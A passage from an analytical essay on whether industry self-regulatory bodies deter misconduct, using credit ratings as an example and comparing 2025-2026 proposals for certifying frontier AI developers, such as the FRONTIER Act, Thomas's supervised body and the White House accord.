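The argument is much weaker for credence goods, because consumers can't see how much restraint they are getting. Suppose an industry body promises restraint worth just over $6 million, but takes bribes and delivers only $2 million. Consumers who believe the promise won't lobby for regulation, and they will be $4 million worse off than if the body had never existed. The body would still deter some misconduct, so it would look useful compared with an unregulated industry.

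*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A self-regulatory body with universal membership may therefore be especially good at forestalling a law, whether or not it enforces its rules.

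These experiments measured people's immediate responses, but actual laws depend on many other things. After Three Mile Island, for example, the creation of INPO didn't stop the government from tightening its own rules. A self-regulatory body is probably more likely to take the place of a law when the public is only mildly concerned and no recent disaster has drawn attention to the industry.

A self-regulatory body can also weaken existing government regulation. If a government leaves routine inspections to the body, officials may lose the knowledge they need to judge its work. An opinion piece on the SEC's reliance on FINRA, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the United States, argues that an agency will struggle to know what is happening in an industry if it doesn't write the rules, examine firms and discipline them itself. The piece doesn't measure this loss of knowledge,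 but the mechanism is plausible. The loss would also make the government's threat to take over less credible, because fewer officials would be able to do the job.

### False assurance, legal protection and barriers to entry

Customers may also become less careful once a self-regulatory body exists. They might otherwise ask for references, avoid firms with a bad name or buy less, but a certificate can lead them to assume that someone else has done the checking. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models customers who can punish an agent by damaging its reputation, or can rely on investigations. It finds that a body's investigations can displace these reputational penalties, leaving agents better off and customers worse off.

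Investigations have an advantage over reputational penalties for honest agents, because they punish only real fraud, while customers may abandon an honest agent who was merely unlucky. But the self-regulatory body decides how often to investigate, and even without bribery it may choose a rate that suits its members.

Legal protection removes another source of deterrence. A government that wants firms to join a scheme may promise certified firms that customers can't sue them, or can sue only for gross negligence. Some recent proposals for certifying AI developers include such protection. If the body checks carefully, a firm must accept strict inspections to get this protection, but if the body takes bribes, the firm can get it by paying a bribe instead. The certificate then becomes more valuable to a bad firm than to a good one, because the bad firm would otherwise face a greater risk of lawsuits.

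A body that controls who may work in an industry can also keep out competitors. Shaked and Sutton (1981), in *The Self-Regulating Profession*, analyse how a profession can control its own size to raise its members' incomes at customers' expense. Restricting entry also affects misconduct. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a body polices its members more strictly when customers have good alternatives, so a body that removes those alternatives has less reason to be strict. However, some restriction may be useful, because expulsion is a serious penalty only if an expelled member can't keep working under another name.

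### What the body adds and what it displaces

We can put these effects together using the simple measure of deterrence from earlier, the chance of being caught multiplied by what it then costs. A firm may fear its industry body, the government and its customers. Suppose that a bribed body catches a breach 10% of the time and charges a bribe of $5,000. It adds $500 of expected punishment:

10% × $5,000 = $500

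If nothing else changes, the body deters more than no body would. But suppose that the government used to catch the same breach 8% of the time and impose a $10,000 penalty. Once the body exists, the government cuts its inspections, and its chance of catching the breach falls to 2%:

(8% − 2%) × $10,000 = $600

The body now does more harm than good, even though it catches more offenders than the government ever did. If customers also stop checking, or lose the right to sue, the deficit is larger. In general, adding a bribed body increases deterrence only if:

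chance of being caught × bribe > deterrence lost from government, courts and customers

A bribed body is therefore reliably better than none only if other enforcement continues and the public stays as careful as before. If either weakens, we have to compare what the body adds with what it displaces. The same comparison applies to an honest body, which is more likely to add more than it displaces because it imposes the full penalty. The calculation treats the three sources of punishment as separate, but a firm that fears all three may be punished only once for the same breach.

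The comparison is harder when a self-regulatory body prevents a future law, since nobody can observe the inspections that the law would have required. A government can reduce the problem by keeping its own inspection budget and powers when it recognises a body, and by ending that recognition on a set date unless someone shows that members' conduct has improved.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings show how a paid certificate can displace other checks once the law relies on it. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with triple-A the highest grade. The agencies are private certifiers rather than industry-run bodies, but they have a similar conflict of interest. They mostly sold ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

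In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers needed to hold against their bonds. Other regulators adopted similar rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds. So a high rating became valuable even to buyers who learned nothing from it, because it let them hold bonds that the rules would otherwise have forbidden or made expensive to hold. For a few years before 2003, the SEC recognised only three agencies, so a more careful newcomer couldn't easily take business from them.

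During the housing boom, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), created by Congress, reported that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

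Future fees gave the rating agencies a reason to be lenient, but other mistakes also contributed to the failed ratings, especially underestimating how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. So we can't use the failed ratings to measure the effect of the fees alone.

All the forms of displacement described above occurred with credit ratings. Regulators used ratings in place of their own judgement about a bank's risks. Many investors bought securities they hadn't analysed and might have avoided without the triple-A grade. The agencies also had unusual legal protection. American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech, and an SEC rule exempted recognised agencies from the liability that other experts face for statements in a bond's sales documents. A law passed in 2006 gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating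 the substance of their ratings.

We can't know how the boom would have gone without ratings, and investors looking for higher returns might have bought risky mortgages anyway. But without ratings, banks would have lost the favourable treatment that the rules gave to triple-A securities. They would have had to hold more capital against these securities or persuade a supervisor that the securities were safe. So lenient ratings could easily have been worse than none, even if they screened out some of the worst securities.

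In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and repealed the rating agencies' exemption from liability. The rating agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print ratings in their sales documents. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for many asset-backed bonds, so issuers couldn't sell those bonds publicly, and the SEC suspended the requirement within days.

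## Which bodies have been proposed to certify frontier AI developers?

At least eight plans for overseeing AI companies appeared in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Some would let a developer hire its own checker, much as bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Others would create a single body for all the leading developers. Most are still proposals, but in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

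Until recently, AI developers mostly policed themselves under safety policies they wrote and could change. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition weakens these policies, because a company that tests its models longer releases them later than its rivals. The government then began to intervene case by case. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and that neither side seemed to think the approach was working.

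### What makes a company a frontier developer?

Informally, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Legal definitions usually start with the amount of computation used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. The bill as introduced prints the figure as 10 × 26, or 260, evidently by mistake.

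The bill then sorts these developers by size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The strictest duties apply only to very large developers.

Thomas would also start with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceeded in July 2026. Computation measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, so he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency, not the industry, would make that change, and it could also designate companies that had arranged their affairs to stay below the threshold.

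In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost every week, and he points out that many model-based thresholds failed to anticipate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Rules for companies could also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

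### Competing private certifiers

Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted it would have to satisfy a certifier that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misused its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal, but the developer would have a defence that an uncertified rival lacked.

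The protection wouldn't extend to other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. If legislators also wanted certifiers to check for algorithmic bias, Ball would add matching protection from civil rights claims. The plan covers software but not self-driving cars or robots.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Thomas describes one safeguard for this kind of scheme, in which every developer that a certifier covers loses its legal protection if one member's safety failure leads the government to withdraw the certifier's authorisation. Members would therefore have a reason to choose a strict certifier and to worry about one another's conduct.

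A California bill, SB 813, has a similar structure. According to Thomas, it would set up a government commission to license "independent verification organisations", which could then grant legal benefits to the AI companies they verified. Companies could choose whether to take part. The bill was still pending in April 2026.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses the same term but would require very large developers throughout the United States to be verified. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, says it developed the independent verification model and supports the bill.

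An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, meaning they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

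The verifier would need access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would have seven more days to tell the developer and the government whether the plan was good enough.

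Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would have to publish it with a summary. It could redact trade secrets, security details and some other material, but would have to explain why. Officials could ask for the full version and challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

A verifier that changed its assessment between reports would have to say so within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

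Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the verification rules, such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government. A poor assessment isn't itself a violation. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and could order further assessments to check a verifier's findings. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

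Ball's plan would protect developers from some lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verification rules would protect the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct.

The bill would also require a narrower annual audit of every large developer. The auditor wouldn't need a licence and would check whether the developer was following its own published safety policy, not whether the policy was good enough. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

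Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a House vote in December. The package grew out of a draft that would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

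### A single supervised body

Thomas published two versions of a plan for a supervised body like FINRA. In both, Congress would require every frontier developer to follow the body's rules, and a government agency would have the final say over the rules. They would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, leaving problems such as job losses and copyright to others.

In the April version, the agency would give the job to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that then included all the major frontier developers except Elon Musk's xAI. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside agency-approved independent directors, and the developers would fund the body through fees.

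In an example Thomas gives, a new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing the model. If the results were unsatisfactory, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

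By July, Thomas had changed the board and the funding. Members would elect a group of industry representatives to the board instead of having one seat each, and independent board members would outnumber those representatives by two or three. A new independent board member would need majority support from both the industry representatives and the existing independent members, and the agency could veto the choice. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The first independent board members couldn't be chosen this way, so Congress would have to name them or set up a selection committee.

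A levy on companies that provide computing power would now fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas chose this partly so that no single developer would have much influence over the budget. The body would set its own budget with the agency's approval, and the law would set upper and lower limits on the levy. He expects skilled engineers to cost about $1 million a year each.

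The body's own enforcement staff would audit developers, from their choice of training data to their monitoring of released models. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests, which a separate technical staff would design. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, with formal hearings only for the hardest cases. The developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

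The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle major violations that called for large fines or suspending a model already in use. The agency could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules. It could ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas includes this power because he expects that an industry body under no pressure would write only enough rules to satisfy the law.

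Thomas would build the supervising agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests advanced models. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. The agency would deal separately with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, by keeping a register of those that had passed its tests.

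Neither version specifies whether the body would publish its examiners' findings. The April version lists publication of companies' safety procedures as a possible rule, but this would not show the public whether companies followed those procedures.

The full plan needs a new law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version with an exemption from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards.

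#### Plans from Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Three other plans for a body like FINRA followed within a few months. In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI policy, and Google's included a body similar to FINRA, which it called a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models as well as American ones. It proposed that, in the long run, each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

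On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for a standards body funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. He wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board, and told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year. He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

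Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, also modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan at the end of July. The SEC has long supervised such bodies but, as Thomas notes, it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

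Thomas, whose July article describes all three plans, found that the proposals made by then broadly agreed on setting standards for models to meet before release. But they didn't specify who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer broke the rules or contested a decision.

### The companies' own standards authority

The White House also drafted an executive order for a public-private body to oversee AI, but the effort stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

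On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

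One proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

In September, the companies' working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, but the group hadn't settled how to divide the work or who could join. The authority would decide which models needed evaluation, and 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Their models could come under the authority's standards later if they became capable enough.

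The working group was also considering leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

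Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned authority on FINRA, but unlike FINRA, it would have no government supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out what powers it would have to enforce its standards.

### The White House accord

Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed new AI regulation, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as did leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, didn't sign either.

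The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't create a certifying body. Instead, each company promises to set up four layers of checks on itself:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
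- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company can choose its own auditor, which needs no government licence. The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act against a company that broke its public promises. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify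 these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns.

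| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say publicly how and when it will build the technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet, and try to convene the board committee that will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

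The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA (2026). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain how it would operate.

### The proposals compared

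The table uses the July version of Thomas's plan, the outline of Ball's plan in his introduction, and Thomas's summary of the Google, Hassabis and Treasury plans. A dash means that these sources, or the news reports about the companies' own authority, give no detail on that point.

| Proposal | Who pays? | Who picks the board? | Must developers take part? | Who tests? | Are findings published? | What sanction follows? | Who supervises? |
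|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private certifiers | — | — | No | Private certifiers | — | No certificate, so no legal protection | Government |
| Thomas's supervised body | Computing providers, through a levy | Developers elect the industry members; both groups on the board approve new independent members, with an agency veto | Yes | The body's staff | — | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension by the agency | A new agency built from CAISI |
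| Google's "FARO" | — | — | — | — | — | — | Federal government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry | — | — | — | — | — | Federal government |
| Treasury plan | — | — | — | — | — | — | SEC |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developers hire them; detailed funding rules to follow | No central board | Yes, if very large | Licensed verifiers | Yes, with redactions | Fines for breaking the verification rules; suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Commerce Department |
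| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | — | The companies' working group is considering leaders | Undecided | Undecided | — | — | Nobody in government |
| White House accord | Each company hires its auditor | No central board; each company names a committee of its own directors | No | Internal team and external auditor | Not among the four commitments | None in the accord | No agency |

Among these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act clearly requires a checker's findings to be published. The developer would publish them, but the verifier would also send a copy directly to the Under Secretary, so the developer couldn't keep an unfavourable report from the government.

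## Would these bodies deter misconduct by AI developers?

Núñez's models centre on a body's choice of whether to expose what it finds. The FRONTIER Act would remove that choice by requiring publication, but most of the other plans leave it open. None of the proposed bodies has started work, so we have to judge them from the models, from bodies in other industries and from how outside AI evaluators work today.

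Misconduct here means breaking a standard the developer claims to meet, for example by releasing a model before finishing the required tests or leaving a bad result out of a report. Building a dangerous model isn't misconduct if the developer reports the danger and takes the agreed precautions.

### Whose good opinion would the body want?

In Núñez's models, the public consists of customers, who pay more when they think a self-regulatory body is vigilant. This assumption fits AI poorly. A company that buys a coding assistant wants it to write good code and keep its secrets. The company loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, so it has little reason to pay extra for an audit of the safeguards against that.

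Insurers would care more because they pay claims, but they pay only up to the policy limit. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers provides policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. An insurer with that limit loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. Thomas adds that cybersecurity insurers have struggled because the data they need are secret and soon out of date.

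That leaves legislators and officials, who can give a body its powers, take them away or replace it with an agency. The government would be the main audience for the companies' planned Standards Authority from the start, because the White House told the companies to agree on standards before it became more involved. For such a body, W is largely the value of the government leaving it in charge.

Officials who hear that the body has exposed a developer could conclude that the body is strict or that the industry is too dangerous to police itself. As we saw, exposure suggests strictness only if strict bodies catch their members more often than lax ones do, which happens only when vigilance does little to reduce misconduct. AI may be one of the unusual industries where this is true. Thomas describes competition strong enough to make Anthropic drop a safety guarantee for new models and OpenAI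 cut its testing time. Developers under that much pressure might cut nearly as many corners under a strict body as under a lax one. The strict body would then find more misconduct and gain a reputation for strictness, but only because it had largely failed to deter its members.

Suppose that a strict body catches its members 30% of the time and a lax one 10%, and that officials think the two kinds equally likely. Exposure raises the probability that the body is strict to 75%, while silence lowers it to about 44%, so exposure is worth about 0.31W. But it may also persuade officials to take over the body's work. If exposure raises the chance of a takeover by h, and a takeover would cost the body D, then:

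R = (bₑ − bₙ)W − hD

If W is $100 million and D is $1 billion, the body would be better off keeping quiet once exposure made a takeover about three percentage points more likely. These figures are illustrative, but a body that exists mainly to keep the government out could easily face a negative R, even if it looked strict.

Some findings couldn't become public in any case. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy observe in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that tests of frontier models will produce national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has done. A report of a particular gap in a model's defences against helping with biological weapons would show attackers where to look. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it would also be an excuse for a cover-up, since outsiders couldn't tell the two apart. A supervised body could send such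 findings to its agency, but the companies' own authority, as planned, would have no such agency.

### How large is the penalty?

The penalty, T, depends mainly on whether a developer needs the body's approval to sell its models. The White House accord doesn't require approval, so a breach brings little more than embarrassment unless another law applies. Under Thomas's plan, the body could hold a model back. Google DeepMind's plan falls in between. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and later have to submit them to sell in the United States.

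A developer that earns $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $820 million in sales during a 30-day suspension, and more if customers switched to a rival for good. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day would total $30 million over the same period for a single violation.

In the basic model, a caught member pays for silence whenever exposure would cost it more (T) than the body would gain from exposing it (R). If exposure is worth $31 million to the body, as in the example above with no takeover risk, and a suspension would cost the developer $820 million, both gain from any payment between those amounts. Splitting the gain evenly would give the body about $425 million, enough to employ 425 engineers for a year at the salaries Thomas expects and about a third of FINRA's $1.3 billion annual budget. Compulsory certification would therefore make an honest body a much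 stronger deterrent, but it would also make the body's silence far more valuable to a caught developer.

As before, the larger bribe could itself deter misconduct, but only if the developer gives up something it values. A cash bribe would meet that condition, but AI developers don't need to use cash.

### Favours that cost the giver nothing

Access to its models is the most useful thing a developer can offer an evaluator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator that writes a damaging report may therefore get less time with the next model, or none. Early access could be very valuable to a body whose standing depends on testing the newest systems, and the developer gives up almost nothing by granting it.

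Núñez's models don't allow for this difference, because the body receives exactly what the member pays. In the earlier worked example, a bribe of 0.5 kept misconduct to about 0.16. Suppose instead that the member does the body a favour worth 0.5 to the body but costing the member only 0.05. The body still has a strong reason to look for misconduct, but the member will commit the maximum of 0.5 however hard the body looks, because the member gains 0.45 even if it is certain to be caught.

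A law can reduce this bargaining power by making access compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would. A developer would still decide how promptly to answer questions and which engineers to make available, so examiners would depend somewhat on its goodwill.

Money is easier to control, because Thomas's levy on computing providers would stop a developer from threatening to withhold its dues. However, some providers have close ties to developers. Google sells computing power and also builds frontier models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the big technology companies as among Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers. Thomas would also set a legal minimum for the levy, which may protect the body better than the choice of who pays, because no provider could push the budget below it.

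The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate funding by purpose. AI companies could pay for testing equipment shared by all evaluators, but not for writing the specifications that define a "safe" or "tested" model. This would protect the rules from company influence better than a levy does. It wouldn't remove the conflict of interest for an examiner who hopes to work for a developer one day, and the proposal notes that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

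### A dozen members

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with unusual political influence. If members of a voluntary body paid equal dues, one departure would remove 8% of the budget with 12 members, but only 0.03% with 3,000. If the largest AI developers left, the body would also lose much of its relevance, because its standards would no longer cover the most capable models, which pose most of the risk. Compulsory membership would stop developers from leaving, though they could still lobby to weaken the body.

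Having few members also makes the body harder to judge. In the earlier example, a strict body catches each member 5% of the time and a lax one 10%. If each member has one chance a year of being caught, a strict body with 12 members would have a 54% chance of catching no one in a year, and a lax body a 28% chance. A year with no one caught would therefore raise the probability that the body is strict only from 1/2 to about 2/3. With 3,000 members, the strict body would catch about 150 a year and the lax one about 300, so they would be easy to tell apart. Officials supervising an AI body might need several years of its record to learn whether it is strict or lax, and the technology could change completely in that time.

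Thomas sees an advantage in having so few members. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an agency and the press could watch a handful of AI companies closely. Because it is much harder to see what happens inside those companies, Thomas also wants strong protection for whistleblowers. He would give the developers' own safety officers a joint committee that could communicate directly with the body's board. An officer can know about a test result that a manager removed from a report, which an outside examiner might never discover.

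#### Do rivals want each other scrutinised?

Thomas argues that these bodies would deter misconduct by AI developers, because each safety rule costs some developers more than others, so some company will always gain when the body enforces it against a rival.

The history of other industries partly supports him. Members have tended to support a body that stops them from hurting one another, and a developer that skips a month of tests hurts its rivals by reaching customers first. On Nasdaq, by contrast, dealers who kept price gaps wide were helping one another. Hilary and Lennox's encouraging study of accountants also found that reviewers were less generous to firms they competed with.

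But a dozen companies that deal with one another for years could also agree, without saying so, to leave each other alone. Suppose that reporting a rival brings a developer a single gain of G, and that the rival then retaliates with complaints costing L in every later year. The developer does better to keep quiet if:

G < δL / (1 − δ)

where δ is again the weight on next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, the gain has to be more than nine times the yearly cost of retaliation before reporting pays. If δ is 0.5, it only has to be larger than the cost of one year. Companies that expect the next year or two to decide the race would care less about retaliation later, so a truce should be harder to keep in AI than in a settled industry.

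Thomas's argument is about enforcing existing rules. Rivalry may make members good at reporting one another's violations, but it gives them less reason to write strong rules, because a weak rule that applies to everyone saves every developer money and gives none an advantage. Thomas relies on the supervising agency to demand stronger rules.

### Harms that fall on outsiders and can't be undone

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and Thomas argues that developers discount the risk of lawsuits after a catastrophe because they would be bankrupt anyway. To deter misconduct, the penalty has to come earlier, when a developer skips a test or hides a result, so the body has to catch the breach before the model does any harm.

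This makes bribery more damaging than it is in the earlier models, which count only how much misconduct members commit. An honest body that catches a breach can also correct it. Suppose an honest body and a bribed one deter developers equally well, cutting dangerous breaches from ten to four in a decade, and each finds half of those four. The honest body stops the two releases it finds, while the bribed body takes payment to allow them, so all four go ahead. Two more breaches would mean two more cheated customers if the misconduct were overpriced repairs, but could mean two more chances of a disaster if it were releasing an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

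A serious accident at one AI developer could bring harsh laws for all of them, just as an accident at one nuclear plant threatened every operator, so members would share an interest in preventing one. But safety is profitable for a nuclear operator even in the short run, while a developer that skips a test usually saves time and money and sees no ill effect.

### Who should have the power to punish?

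Thomas's main defence against capture is the board's independent majority. FINRA's board already has one, with 12 public members and 10 from industry, but critics still consider its enforcement weak. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases and had to rely on public information, so its count isn't neutral or exact, but those limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Better Markets, an advocacy group that Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. We don't know how FINRA would have behaved with an industry majority, but its record suggests that a public majority is not enough to produce strict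 enforcement.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that gradually change the board's priorities. It also compares industry funding to the credit-rating model in which bond issuers paid for their own ratings. Thomas's levy partly addresses the funding concern, but his appointment rule may worsen composition drift. The rule gives industry representatives a say over new independent members so that the whole industry respects them, but it would also let developers block anyone they expected to be strict.

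Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a self-regulatory body could be one piece of AI regulation, but he objects to relying on it alone. He warns against a system that entrenches a few companies at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that the comparison with FINRA can mislead because FINRA enforces laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. AI has no comparable body of law, so an AI version of FINRA would mostly enforce rules that its own board had written.

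Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is much friendlier to the idea, credits the SEC with supplying a "public backstop". These objections therefore apply most strongly to the companies' own Standards Authority, which would copy FINRA but have no supervisor like the SEC. Thomas's plan keeps the supervisor but would need a new law, while the companies can start their version without new legislation.

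Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that companies should police themselves at all. In *Slippery slop*, she points out that AI developers are already subject to laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices, and she wants officials to enforce them now. She compares the current promises with Meta's self-governance efforts from around 2018, which seemed to her intended mainly to forestall government scrutiny. Her argument matters even to supporters of Thomas's plan, because lawsuits and prosecutions add to what a developer risks, and a self-regulatory body can't bargain them away unless the law creating it grants immunity.

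#### The case for a government examiner

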